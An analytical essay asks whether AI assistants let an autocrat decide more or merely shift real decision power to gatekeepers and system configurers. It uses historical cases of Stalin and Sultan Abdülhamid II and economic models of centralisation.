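# Do AI assistants expand an autocrat's attention bottleneck or only move it?

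## What is a ruler's attention bottleneck, and what is in dispute?

An autocrat is a ruler whom no court, parliament or party can overrule. Autocrats can decide any matter, but they have time to decide very few in person, because each one requires reading a report and making up their mind about it. This limit is the ruler's attention bottleneck. Autocrats have long coped with it by having secretaries, ministers and governors settle most matters in their name.

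AI systems that can read, sort and write have led to a dispute about the old limit on a ruler's attention. One side expects AI assistants to widen the bottleneck, so that one person can govern what used to take a whole layer of officials. The other side expects AI to speed up the rest of the state as well, leaving the ruler to decide a smaller share of what happens than before.

### Why an unchallenged ruler decides so little

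Invented but moderate numbers can illustrate the scale of the bottleneck. A ruler who spends ten hours a day on decisions, 300 days a year, and a quarter of an hour on each matter decides 12,000 matters a year. Half a million civil servants who each settle ten matters a day, 220 days a year, settle 1.1 billion. The ruler then decides about one matter in 90,000. Even if that figure is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, officials settle nearly every matter without the ruler.

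Absolute power does little to relieve the bottleneck. Gregory and Harrison (2005), in *Allocation under Dictatorship*, surveyed research in the Soviet archives and found that from about 1932 Stalin got his way on every matter. But even though he spent some 1,700 hours in official meetings in 1934, he and his Politburo, the party's ruling committee, could make only a few of the important decisions. They delegated much of the rest, which created what Gregory and Harrison call a nested dictatorship, with many smaller dictators below Stalin.

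A ruler who delegates decisions to a minister saves attention, but loses out whenever the minister wants something different and is hard to monitor. Economists who study delegation call the ruler the principal and the minister the agent. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI as an aid to decisions, cites a result from this literature that delegation is efficient only when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's.

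A ruler has particular trouble finding out whether ministers carry out orders. When an order fails, the ruler may be unable to tell whether a minister made an honest mistake, quietly disobeyed, or was given a bad order. In *Plan Failures and Interventions under Stalin*, Markevich modelled a dictator who cannot tell whether an order failed because the agent behaved opportunistically or because the order itself contained a mistake, and so does not know whether to punish the agent or help.

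Ministers may also plot against the ruler. *Dictators and Their Viziers* models this relationship as a game in which the dictator cannot credibly promise failed plotters any punishment milder than death. The paper gives this as one reason why democracies generally have more talented people in government. The dictator's threats are also weakest against the plots most likely to succeed, since a dictator who has been overthrown cannot punish the plotters.

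Distrust also leads officials to send decisions back up. According to Gregory and Harrison, Soviet officials knew that anyone above them could revise their decisions, so they passed even trivial questions to their superiors. A ruler could in principle save much attention by setting general rules and letting others apply them. But rules that officials can rely on also constrain the ruler, and the archives show that Stalin's economy had few stable rules and constant exceptions to those.

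### Information uses up attention

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave the classic account of this scarcity in his 1971 paper "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World". He argued that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Most of the cost of a report is therefore the reader's time. When Simon's friends followed his suggestion to calculate what their newspaper cost them, including the value of their reading time, the total usually alarmed them.

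His example from government is a foreign ministry whose teletypes fell behind on incoming dispatches whenever world events picked up. The ministry replaced the teletypes with line printers of much greater capacity, but apparently nobody asked whether the foreign minister could take in the larger volume (quoted in Caulfield, 2018, *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*).

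Simon concluded from this that any aid to attention, whether a computer or a new office, reduces the net demand on everyone else's attention "only if it absorbs more information previously received by others than it produces". In his shorthand, it must be one that "listens and thinks more than it speaks" (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015).

The words "previously received by others" matter because a new office saves the ruler reading only if it takes over pages the ruler used to read. If it reads 500 such pages a day and hands over 20, it saves the ruler 480 pages. If it instead reads 50,000 pages of provincial reports that nobody in the capital had ever opened, and again hands over 20, it adds 20 pages to the ruler's day. The ruler may be much better informed, and the 20 pages may be worth the time, but the ruler has less time left than before. An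 AI assistant could do either, or both at once.

Simon described two ways a system can conserve attention, in a passage that *Information and Attention* quotes from the same talk. The system can receive and store information that other people would otherwise have to receive, or it can filter and transform information so that its output takes less time to absorb than the input would have. Neither amounts to making the decision. The political scientist Karl Deutsch, who spoke on the same occasion, treated attention as a series of operations, which Caulfield lists: noticing what deserves attention, keeping track of it, working out what it resembles, choosing a response, carrying it out and learning from the result. An assistant that takes over the noticing still leaves the ruler to choose the responses, and possibly more of them than before.

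### One petition, and who decided it

Suppose a widow in a provincial town sends the ruler a four-page letter asking for the cancellation of her late husband's tax debt. Her letter is one of 400 that reach the palace that day. The clerk who reads it could send a standard refusal or pass it to the tax ministry, but puts it in the ruler's tray with nine others. Sorting incoming matters and choosing which ones the ruler sees is called triage. The clerk then summarizes the four pages in three lines. This is also triage, within a single case, because the clerk is choosing which facts the ruler sees.

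A second clerk writes a reply that cancels half the debt. This is drafting, which means preparing orders, replies and options for the ruler to approve, change or reject. The ruler takes ninety seconds to read the three lines, glance at the reply and sign.

The ruler is the nominal decision-maker, the person in whose name the decision goes out. The effective locus of decision is the person, office or system whose choice actually fixes the outcome, and a signature doesn't show who or what that is. If the ruler would have signed a letter cancelling all of the debt, or none of it, just as readily, the second clerk decided the widow's case. If the ruler knew enough to spot a wrong figure and would have struck it out, the ruler decided it. And if the clerk wrote "half" only because the ruler had ordered last year that widows pay half, the ruler had settled the case before the widow wrote. The first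 clerk or the ministry decided the 390 letters that never reached the tray, regardless of whose name is on the replies.

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the official right to decide, from real authority, which *Behavioural feasible set* summarises as belonging to whoever controls information and initiative. The sociologist Max Weber argued in a 1918 essay, translated into Polish as *Panowanie urzędników a przywództwo polityczne* (Weber 1996), that real rule in a modern state consists of daily administration, not monarchs' pronouncements, and so unavoidably rests with officials.

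Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who had served the Nazi regime, wrote in a 1954 dialogue, published in Russian as *Разговор о власти и о доступе к властителю* (Schmitt 2007), that even the most absolute monarch depends on reports and advisers, and can take in at most a tiny fraction of the facts, lies and proposals that arrive every hour. Anyone who reports to the ruler therefore has a share of the power. Such a person is a gatekeeper, meaning whoever or whatever controls what reaches the ruler. Schmitt thought that gatekeepers matter more when power is more concentrated, and that bypassing one only creates another. Frederick the Great of Prussia grew so distrustful in old age that he spoke openly only to his valet, who became influential as a result.

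Schmitt accepted that good institutions can limit the abuses of gatekeeping, though he doubted that any could abolish it. Deutsch suggested using several overlapping channels, so that no single filter can permanently remove something important. These channels take up more of the ruler's attention, which is already scarce.

An autocrat's signature is thus weaker evidence of control than it looks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI systems might cause catastrophic harm, lists adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse as conditions for a reviewer's approval to mean much. An autocrat is free to refuse, but has little time and gets information from the same clerks whose draft is up for approval.

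### Reach and coverage

How much a ruler decides can mean two things. Reach is the number of matters the ruler personally decides in a year. Coverage is the share of decisions important to the ruler that the ruler makes personally. Signing unread drafts adds to neither. Decision volume is the number of decisions the state makes in a year, whether by people or machines. An increase in volume affects coverage only to the extent that the ruler cares about the extra decisions.

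Suppose the ruler with 3,000 hours a year cares about 48,000 decisions a year, and an assistant cuts the time for each from fifteen minutes to five without making the ruler's judgement any worse.

| Situation | Reach | Decisions that matter to the ruler | Of these, decided by the ruler | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 12,000 | 48,000 | 12,000 | 25% |
| Assistant, state unchanged | 36,000 | 48,000 | 36,000 | 75% |
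| Assistant, five times as many decisions that matter | 36,000 | 240,000 | 36,000 | 15% |
| Assistant, state unchanged, poor triage | 36,000 | 48,000 | 7,200 | 15% |

Reach triples in each row that has an assistant. Coverage triples in one of those rows and falls in the other two, in one because the state makes more decisions and in the other because the assistant sends the ruler mostly trivial ones. A ruler in either of those two cases might not notice the fall, because rulers can count the orders they sign but can't see the decisions that never reach them. They could feel more in control while covering less.

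### Two views of what AI will do

The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, have a model in which the forces behind both views appear. It concerns firms. A headquarters faces N local managers, each with an asset such as a shop, and can process the affairs of only K of them. Coordination from the centre multiplies the return on a manager's effort by λ (lambda), and α (alpha) is the fraction of that return, before the multiplier, that the manager could get alone. Central ownership is sure to beat local ownership if

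λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 managers, a capacity K of 20 and α at one half, coordination would have to multiply returns about 7.6 times. If AI raises K to 100, the required multiple falls to about 1.5, but if the number of managers then also grows fivefold, to 500, it rises back to 7.5. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the gain in capacity to outweigh the effect of having more to manage, and they predict more centralisation. They grant that machines may also multiply the contingencies to consider, which they call a "red queen" scenario, after the Lewis Carroll character who must run to stay in place. K is the capacity of a whole headquarters, machines included, so it could rise without any gain in the ruler's personal capacity.

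On the expansion view, AI assistants will let one person oversee far more of a state. They can read every petition and report, pick out the few that need the ruler, summarize them and draft replies, all without a minister's ambitions. The ruler can then handle more in the same time, with fewer officials in between, and take back decisions that now rest with ministries. Defenders of this view have to show that coverage rises as well as reach. For that, triage must seldom leave out what the ruler would have wanted to see, and approval must remain a real choice at the faster pace. They also need an estimate of how many AI agents one person can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors, which *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats as crucial to establish.

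On the relocation view, the ruler will fall behind even if the assistants work as promised, because the ministries will have AI too. In an AI-run administration, where AI systems make or effectively settle many individual decisions, permits, tax assessments, police checks and purchases no longer wait for an official, and they come faster than any assistant can bring them to one person. Effective control over decisions then moves to the systems, the people who configure them and whatever controls what reaches the ruler. Defenders of this view have to show that many of the additional decisions matter to the ruler, since a billion more trivial ones would leave coverage unchanged, and explain why assistants built on the same technology could not keep up. They also have to address the case of the widow who pays half, because if the machines faithfully apply rules that the ruler laid down, the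 ruler may still be the one deciding, however many cases go unseen.

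## Did earlier aids let rulers oversee more?

Rulers had help with the attention bottleneck long before AI assistants. Besides secretaries, they had the telegraph from the nineteenth century and later the telephone, which let them hear from distant provinces and reply quickly. If such aids expand oversight, rulers who rely on them should personally decide a larger share of the matters they care about. If the aids only move the bottleneck, decisions should concentrate among the people who operate them or supply the reports.

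Joseph Stalin in the 1930s and Abdülhamid II, the Ottoman sultan from 1876 to 1909, are useful cases because both distrusted their ministers and took over decisions that others used to make. Each ruler changed his staff, ministers and working methods at roughly the same time, so historians can't isolate the effect of any one aid. But they can use the paperwork to trace who made which decisions.

### Stalin's paperwork

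In *Bergson's Basic Hypothesis and the Soviet Archives*, the economist Paul Gregory (2003) reconstructed the Politburo's workload from party records. The Politburo normally considered about 3,000 issues a year. Its meeting on 5 March 1932 had 69 participants and 171 agenda items, so even an eight-hour session would have left less than three minutes per item. Stalin took on more and more of this work himself. His private meetings in 1934 took up 1,700 hours, enough to fill over 200 working days of eight hours each, and his reading came on top of that.

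Stalin had plenty of assistance. Nearly every letter from Lazar Kaganovich, his deputy in the party, set out several options and asked for his opinion, almost as an AI assistant would. Distance was no great obstacle. *Leaders and Their Institutions*, by the historian E. A. Rees, describes how the two men kept working through Stalin's long summer holidays, sometimes sending each other three or four long telegrams a day and, from 1936, increasingly using the telephone.

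These channels carried large and small matters jumbled together. Stalin might order the execution of officials and the dismissal of the transport minister, then, in the same letter or another, take up vegetable growing near Moscow, the renaming of a square, or whether a bridge should have one lane or two.

Gregory calls the mechanism behind this the dictator's curse. An official who settles a matter alone is blamed if it goes wrong, so asking Stalin first is much safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the official dreads punishment a thousand times as much as the embarrassment of bothering Stalin with a trifle. Then it makes sense to ask whenever the chance of trouble is higher than one in a thousand, and few matters on a minister's desk are safer than that. That ratio isn't far-fetched under a ruler who had officials shot.

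The rest of the curse falls on the ruler. When officials send up nearly everything, he can no longer assume that a matter is important because it reached him, so he has to read them all to find the grave ones. Stalin's officials protected themselves against misses, which are important matters that nobody passes up, by sending him many false alarms, which are unimportant matters that somebody does. Reading those took up his time. Gregory adds a cause peculiar to a command economy. Without market prices to show what was scarce, even honest officials had trouble telling important matters from trivial ones.

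On 13 September 1933 Stalin tried to reduce his workload by ordering his colleagues to decide for themselves, and soon. He refused to look at their proposals about schools and colleges, and complained that the paper they sent him was "piling up to my chest". A few weeks later he berated the Politburo for distributing tractors against his instructions and wrote to Kaganovich, "I insist on my opinion!" This showed his colleagues that they could not take the September order at face value.

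Stable rules might have given officials some protection, but Gregory argues that superiors at every level had reason to avoid them, because rules would have reduced their power in an economy that depended on exchanging favours.

### What Stalin's officials kept for themselves

According to Gregory (2004), in *The Political Economy of Stalinism*, thousands or even hundreds of thousands of decisions fell due each month, quarter and year. If the yearly total was 300,000, a figure from the middle of that range, the Politburo's 3,000 issues made up one percent.

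One percent could be enough if it included the decisions that mattered most, but it often didn't. Gregory found that the leadership consistently set two figures that had a practical effect, the grain collections and the distribution of investment money among agencies. Politburo members also argued at length about tons of steel, peat and truck designs, but this changed little. Once a ministry had its investment budget, it could spend the money largely as it liked, often on projects without a cost estimate. When the finance ministry or the state bank tried to impose some discipline, producers accused the planners of sabotaging vital state projects. Ministries and their branches also drew up the balances of output and supply, so producers made most of the key choices about who got what, although the centre formally made the decisions.

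The size of the staffs helps to explain this. Gregory reports in *The Dictator's Orders* that in January 1930 the party's Central Committee had a total staff of 375, fewer than 250 of whom helped to formulate the leadership's economic wishes, pass them on and check the results. Gosplan, the state planning commission, employed 900, and each major industrial ministry employed more than 10,000. On the small planning staff attached to the government, one person and a secretary handled all automobile and aviation business. The Politburo could have hired more people, but Gregory suggests that its members may not have wanted a large staff that might dilute their power, or may have thought that too few people were reliable enough.

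Officials sent Stalin a great deal to decide yet kept many of the real decisions, probably because they chose which matters to send up. Ministers would have sent him the decisions they least wanted to make, those that might get them blamed, and kept the matters that they understood better than anyone above them and wanted to control.

Stalin noticed some of this and wrote to Vyacheslav Molotov, his prime minister, complaining that Gosplan's specialists were allocating the funds while the Politburo was turning "from a directing body into a court of appeals". His remedy was to hound the specialists out of Moscow. Rees writes that in September 1931 Stalin had a similar worry about the ministries. Sergo Ordzhonikidze, who ran heavy industry, kept bringing matters to the Politburo to overturn decisions that the government or the Politburo itself had already made. Stalin warned Kaganovich that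 this would reduce the Politburo to rubber-stamping what the ministries wanted.

Stalin complained, in a remark that Gregory quotes, that his associates knew he couldn't know everything and "they want to make me a rubber stamp". They settled their disagreements before they came to him, or pretended to have none. A ruler who receives one agreed proposal can approve it or send it back, but learns little about the alternatives. Stalin therefore valued Nikolai Voznesensky, the head of Gosplan, who brought his objections to him in person. In December 1947 Stalin wanted to cut the investment plan from 60 billion rubles to 40 billion. Voznesensky persuaded him to accept 50 billion, and the plan he finally signed was for 55 billion. But Voznesensky's colleagues later conspired against him, and the regime executed him for treason, which probably discouraged others from disagreeing openly.

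During the 1930s Stalin also cut out much of the committee work. According to Rees, the Politburo held 47 meetings in 1932 and only 9 in 1936, and real power passed to face-to-face meetings in Stalin's Kremlin office. This gave great importance to Poskrebyshev, the personal secretary who ran that office, and Gregory counts him among the most powerful figures in the Soviet administration. Poskrebyshev did not fully control what Stalin heard, though. Stalin's office diary for 1924 to 1953 lists more than 7,000 different visitors, and Rees points out that Stalin used these meetings to question lower officials without going through their superiors.

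On some matters, Stalin oversaw more than a less driven ruler would have. Rees judges that he was closely involved in every major field of policy and imposed his will on its priorities. But by 1938 his office meetings dealt largely with defence and security and could not also coordinate the economy. The single industrial ministry of 1932 had become 22 by 1941. The growing burden of administration fell on the government apparatus, and Rees thinks that this threatened to cut Stalin off from some of the vital functions of the state. Stalin may have overseen most of what mattered to him if he cared only about defence, security and grain, but his letters about bridges and bread prices suggest that he cared about a great deal more.

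### The sultan's telegrams

Abdülhamid's case is closer to the present dispute, because he relied on a new communication technology to get around his ministers. During the Tanzimat, the reform period before his reign, sultans had left most government business to the grand vizier (the chief minister) and the other ministers. Gökhan Çetinsaya (2016), in *II. Abdülhamid’in İç Politikası*, describes how Abdülhamid moved power from the ministers to his own palace, Yıldız. He followed policies in fine detail from first idea to execution. Over time the palace took direct control of military and civil institutions, appointments and promotions, with the justice ministry as the only exception.

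Officially, a provincial report went from the governor to the interior minister, then to the grand vizier, and only then to the sultan. Someone at each stop could delay, soften or drop it. Sultan Abdülhamid instead wrote directly to provincial officials. Local notables also had representatives at the palace who, with the help of the telegraph, could put requests before him without waiting for official channels. The telegraph had reached the empire some two decades before he took the throne, but the change came only with a sultan who wanted the messages to come to him.

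The ministers understood that they were losing control over what reached the sultan. In 1895 the grand vizier, Cevad Pasha, asked that all business go through the Porte again, and that people send telegrams only there instead of to several places about the same matter. Abdülhamid refused. He replied that he would then know only what the grand vizier chose to submit, and that even if not one stone were left standing in the country, nobody else could tell him so. He called the proposal dictatorship. His answer was self-serving, but it accurately described how a gatekeeper can limit what a ruler knows.

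A contemporary historian, İbnülemin, wrote that the grand viziers had become scarecrows. Said Pasha, who held the office several times, complained that he had kept the responsibility but lost the authority. During his term of 1901 to 1903, the palace appointed a new education minister without telling him, and he found out when he saw a stranger at a cabinet meeting and asked the person next to him who the man was.

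So the ministers lost a great deal of power, but the sultan did not necessarily make all their former decisions himself. When the Porte submitted a proposal, Abdülhamid referred it to one of several palace commissions. The commission wrote an opinion, his advisers commented on it, and he made the final decision. Çetinsaya finds that he mostly accepted the advice as it stood, and that the advisers and commissions worked like an alternative government. He chose them above all for loyalty, so their advice may have matched what he already wanted. Where it didn't, decisions had in effect moved from the ministries to the palace commissions.

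The clearest numbers concern the secretariat, the office through which Sultan Abdülhamid II corresponded with the outside world. Kanat (2017), in *II. Abdülhamid Döneminde Mâbeyn-i Hümâyûn’un Başlıca Fonksiyonları*, treats it as the institution from which he began building his new way of governing. It had 4 secretaries in 1877 and 25 by the end of the century, according to Ürkmez and Akbulut (2022), in *Sultan II. Abdülhamid’in Başkâtibi Tahsin Paşa*. The staff grew about sixfold, while the sultan's own time stayed the same. The extra secretaries could have saved him a lot of reading, but they also handled far more matters before he saw them, if he saw them at all.

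Two of these secretaries show how differently the same post could work. Tahsin Pasha, chief secretary from 1894 to 1908, had only a basic secondary education and spoke no foreign language. Contemporaries called him the sultan's mirror. One newspaper owner, relying on friends who worked in the palace, wrote that Tahsin passed orders out and papers in without adding any thoughts of his own. The second secretary, İzzet Pasha, ranked below him and was clever and ambitious. Arminius Vambery, a Hungarian scholar who advised the sultan, called İzzet the real master of the palace and the country. He wrote that ambassadors had to spend hours in İzzet's little room before they could see the sultan, and that İzzet carefully kept possible rivals away. A pamphlet from after the sultan's fall named a postal and telegraph official who gave İzzet important news. İzzet had many enemies and Vambery liked a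 good story, so some of this is probably exaggerated. But Ürkmez and Akbulut conclude that both secretaries had more influence than most ministers.

Tahsin's appointment shows how hard it can be to tell who made a decision. The sultan sent Said Pasha a list of candidates and asked for his view. Said did not want the responsibility, so he answered that whichever name the sultan preferred would be the right one. His answer is another example of the dictator's curse, forty years before Stalin complained about his paperwork. The sultan sent the list back and insisted, and Said chose Tahsin. Abdülhamid then told Tahsin that he had chosen him himself. That may be true, since others at the palace had also recommended Tahsin, but the sultan's word is weak evidence for it.

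Abdülhamid's main defence against his secretaries was their rivalry. The journalist Celal Nuri wrote that if Tahsin and İzzet agreed, even on the most ordinary matter, the sultan would take it as a conspiracy and lose a night's sleep. Like Stalin with Voznesensky, he used disagreement to find out which matters needed his decision.

Even so, while the telegraph had helped Abdülhamid take decisions away from his ministers, in the worst crises he still needed a trusted man on the spot. He opposed wider powers for governors on principle. When Said asked him to let governors in the Balkans send troops after bandits, he objected that a provincial army had once marched on the capital. But as Çetinsaya shows, he gave way when local conflicts got out of control and foreign powers began to interfere. In 1895 he appointed an inspector with broad authority over the governors of Anatolia, and in 1902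 another for three provinces in Macedonia. He regarded these appointments as the lesser evil.

### Fear of blame and the supply of trusted people

Stalin and Abdülhamid ran short of people they could trust well before they ran short of information. The Politburo kept its staff very small, perhaps partly because it lacked reliable recruits. Abdülhamid could have found a better-educated chief secretary who knew foreign languages, but he chose Tahsin for his obedience and his experience with paperwork. With software, a ruler who finds one assistant trustworthy can run thousands of copies of it, whereas Abdülhamid's palace took about twenty years to go from 4 secretaries to 25.

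An AI assistant also has no career or family to protect. If the ruler wants fewer false alarms and accepts that some important matters will be missed, the assistant can apply that instruction to every case with no fear of punishment for a miss. Kaganovich and his colleagues could not follow Stalin's order of September 1933 without that fear. If the dictator's curse came only from the sorters' fear, software could remove much of it.

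But copies of one assistant will tend to agree with one another, even when they are wrong. Abdülhamid learned something whenever Tahsin and İzzet disagreed, and Stalin learned from Voznesensky's objections. To get such disagreement from AI assistants, a ruler would have to set up rival ones.

People still influence what an AI assistant passes up to the ruler. Someone chooses how important a matter must look before the assistant passes it up, and that person answers to the ruler for every miss. Ministers still write many of the reports the assistant reads, and they can still mark a case as too sensitive for them to settle. With the invented odds from Stalin's ministries, an engineer who fears punishment a thousand times as much as a complaint about clutter will tell the assistant to pass up anything with more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of mattering, and the papers will pile up as before.

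## How could AI assistants let one ruler oversee far more?

Suppose a ruler gets past the problem of the frightened engineer and has assistants that pass up roughly what the ruler would want to see. Whether they let the ruler oversee more then depends on how much of the ruler's time they save. An assistant can save time only on steps where the ruler was already spending it, and much of the work of government never took any of the ruler's time.

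### One request, from the governor's letter to the finished repair

Suppose the governor of a river province writes that a dam above a town is leaking and asks for 40 million to repair it before the spring floods. He attaches a thirty-page engineering report. If the ruler spends fifteen minutes on the request, the time might divide as follows. The figures are invented, and "before" means with an ordinary secretary.

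| Step | Ruler's minutes before | Ruler's minutes with an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | 0 | 0 |
| Sorting | 3 | 1 |
| Summary | 4 | 1 |
| Options | 3 | 1 |
| Choosing | 1 | 1 |
| Draft order | 2 | 0.5 |
| Check that the order was carried out | 2 | 0.5 |
| Total | 15 | 5 |

An AI assistant can read material that clerks never had time for, such as a dam's instrument readings, five years of repair bills and townspeople's letters about wet cellars. The ruler then has evidence besides a governor's word, as Abdülhamid did when local notables could telegraph the palace. Using the assistant to process incoming mail doesn't save the ruler time, because clerks already do that.

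Sorting saves the ruler time otherwise spent on trivial papers that other people send. If one trivial paper arrives with every serious one, and the ruler needs three minutes to see that it is trivial, each serious matter takes three extra minutes. An assistant that lets through one trivial paper for every three serious ones cuts this to one minute on average. Sorting may also matter beyond the time it saves. *Behavioural feasible set* cites a theory of organisations in which bad decisions often start because nobody notices a problem or reports it to superiors, and less often because of poor analysis.

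A ruler who would skim a thirty-page report for four minutes, because reading it all would take an hour, can read an AI assistant's half-page summary in one minute. If the summary is good, the ruler also learns about a crack described on page 22, which skimming would probably have missed.

To find out what else could be done, the ruler used to telephone the finance minister, ask what it would cost to lower the water level instead, and wait for an answer. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, is building an AI agent to help with this part of his own job. Zillman (2026), in *What Mark Zuckerberg's AI sidekick could teach CEOs about leading by example*, writes that it already gets him information faster than asking several people would. According to The Next Web (2026), it speeds up his access to information and leaves executive decisions to him. Such an assistant saves the ruler a few minutes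 on the telephone and perhaps a week of waiting. Waiting takes none of his attention, but he has to recall the question when the answer arrives.

Choosing takes as long as before, unless the ruler thinks less. Drafting saves a minute or two of dictating and correcting.

The last step, checking whether orders were carried out, may be worth the most because rulers so often skip it. An official who ignores an order can count on the ruler moving on to other matters within months. An assistant can compare every order with the invoices, photographs and water levels that follow it, and report only the failures to the ruler. This would help with the problem Markevich modelled, in which a dictator can't tell whether an order failed because the agent disobeyed or because the order was bad. If money for a dam reached the province in January but no contractor received any, the ruler has reason to suspect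 the governor. If the contractor did everything the order required and the dam still leaks, the order was probably wrong.

Cutting the time spent on each matter from fifteen minutes to five, as in the earlier example, triples the number the ruler can decide. Better software could shorten every step except choosing. If the other steps took no time, the ruler could decide 180,000 matters a year at one minute each, fifteen times as many as without an assistant. To decide more, the ruler would have to think for less than a minute about each matter or let something else choose.

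Few leaders have tested savings of this kind. Zillman cites a survey of more than 6,000 senior executives in four countries, in which nearly 70 percent used AI at work for less than an hour a week and 28 percent did not use it at all.

### Fewer officials in between

Assistants might also extend a ruler's oversight by replacing the people between the ruler and the lowest clerk. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, and Roelof Botha, an investor on its board, make the business case for this in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*. They trace hierarchies back to the Roman army and argue that large organisations need many layers because a leader can manage only three to eight people. The main job of the people in the middle, they say, is to relay information up and down. Block's staff work remotely and leave a written record of nearly everything they do. The company wants AI to turn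 that record into a constantly updated picture of what people are building and where they are stuck, so that managers no longer have to relay this information.

If everyone supervises eight people, a ruler with half a million civil servants needs seven levels of staff, with six officials between the ruler and a clerk at the bottom. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta's AI team has fifty employees to each manager. At that ratio, the state would need only four levels, leaving three gatekeepers between the ruler and the clerk instead of six.

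Dorsey said in an interview, Sequoia's *Jack Dorsey*, that at most about five people now stand between him and anyone at Block. He said he wants two or three, and that ideally all 6,000 employees would report to him. If he worked the ruler's 3,000 hours a year and divided them equally among the employees, each would get half an hour. In practice, they would report to the software, and he would consult it.

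When the interviewer suggested that AI would make most of the decisions in such a company, Dorsey and Botha both disagreed. Dorsey wants customers to make most of them through what they ask for, while staff judge whether each request fits the company. Both men also want employees to act without waiting for instructions. Cutting out middle management at Block is therefore meant to move decisions down to staff and out to customers, rather than up to Dorsey. He says that the company now develops products faster with nearly half its staff gone (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). This is a chief executive's account of his own reorganisation, and the company could get faster even as his share of its decisions fell.

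An autocrat could use the same software for the opposite purpose, keeping the full picture of the state private and showing each official only a small part of it. Block's experience so far doesn't show whether one person could make use of such a picture.

### The chief executive as software

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described a much more radical version of central oversight in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay he developed with the AI forecasters Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. It is about companies whose workers and managers are all AIs as capable as people. Patel gave a 25 percent chance that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

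Patel's example is Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who can't directly oversee 200,000 employees. An AI version of him could run on as many chips as Google gave it, and its copies could replace all 30,000 of Google's middle managers. They would plan every product, review every code change and answer every customer. A central model, which Patel calls "mega-Sundar", would absorb what all the copies learned and send out new ones. Patel thinks Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year running this model. The principal-agent problem would disappear inside the firm because all the copies would have the same goals.

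Abdülhamid and Stalin wanted a centre that sees everything, but in this arrangement that centre is an AI, and the human Pichai has no more hours in the day than before. Patel expects the principal-agent problem to get worse between the AI executives, who would know everything, and the shareholders, who would know almost nothing. A human autocrat who ran a state this way would be in the shareholders' position, with the right to give orders but very little idea of what was going on. This would matter less if the AIs were copies of the autocrat and decided as the autocrat would, which depends on how faithful such copies can be.

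Patel and Erdil disagree about why large organisations drift from their founders' wishes. In a later interview, *AGI is still 30 years away*, Erdil stressed that a firm can shape what its AI workers want, whereas with people it can only choose whom to hire. Patel thought incentives mattered less than bandwidth, the difficulty of getting one person's vision into thousands of heads. Erdil agreed about bandwidth, but suspected that firms need a shared vision partly because people's incentives differ. Autocrats have usually had both problems. Stalin's colleagues hid their disagreements from him, and he also had no time to hear them all. An assistant that only carries more information would leave the incentive problem unsolved.

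### When it pays to run things from the centre

Patel's essay has no equations, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model the same change mathematically and show what has to be true for a stronger centre to win.

A headquarters might run a chain of cafés. Each manager can put in effort that no contract could spell out, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. How hard she tries depends on what she expects to gain. If she owns the café, she benefits from her effort even if she falls out with headquarters, because she could carry on alone. If headquarters owns it, she couldn't do that, so she tries less hard.

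The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because so much useful knowledge is local and hard to pass on. In the model, the manager's knowledge therefore stays in her head. Headquarters gains nothing by owning her ovens, since it can't use them without her, so local ownership is always better. AI can change this by turning local knowledge into data that can be passed on. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to digitised records, systems that learn from recordings of skilled people at work, and patterns that no person would have spotted. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's analysts can now see it in the sales data.

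Once knowledge can travel, the next limit is how much of it the centre can work through. That limit is the K̄ in their condition for central ownership to be sure of winning:

λ > (N / K̄) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

As before, N is the number of managers, K̄ (earlier written K) is the number whose affairs headquarters can process, λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the return on effort, and α is the share of the uncoordinated return that a manager could earn alone.

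The condition comes from adding up the managers' incentives under each arrangement. The model splits the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule that pays each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could have joined. Take 100 managers and an α of one half, and count as 1 the return on a manager's effort when she works with headquarters on her own café alone. The rule gives this return a weight of (N − 1)/(2(N + 1)), or about 0.49. What she could earn alone gets a weight of one half, because headquarters joins after her in half of the possible orders. Under local ownership her incentive is therefore 0.49 plus half of 0.5, which makes 0.74, and the hundred managers together have 74. (A further term is the same under both arrangements and drops out.)

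Under central ownership nobody has a fallback, and coordination benefits only the managers whose cafés headquarters has time for. It is worth 0.49 × λ for each of them. If headquarters can handle 10 cafés (K̄ = 10), the total is 4.9 × λ, which exceeds 74 only if λ is above about 15. Coordination would have to make a manager's effort fifteen times as productive, which seems implausible for a café. If AI raises K̄ to 100, the total becomes 49 × λ and the threshold falls to about 1.5, which a good supply chain might achieve. But with 1,000 managers and K̄ still at 100, the threshold is back at about 15, because it depends on the ratio of managers (N) to K̄.

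Besiroglu made the same point in the interview with Patel, saying that as the economy grows, the ability to collect and process information improves, but the need for it also increases. Patel gave the example that Apple, with today's computers, could probably plan the economy of the ancient city of Uruk but couldn't plan today's world economy. The expansion and relocation views differ mainly on whether AI makes N grow as fast as K̄ in a state.

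The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It counts only the managers' effort, so central ownership can still be better below the threshold if headquarters' own effort is valuable enough. The model also includes a case that Soviet officials would have recognised. If headquarters owns a café but never gets round to its affairs, the manager has neither the authority to act nor any help from above, so a centre that takes over more than it can process does worse than one that leaves things alone.

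Soviet planners hoped for a larger K̄ long before AI. In 1962 the computer scientist Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network to help them allocate resources. The authorities balked at the cost, which was more than a trillion dollars in today's money, according to Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*.

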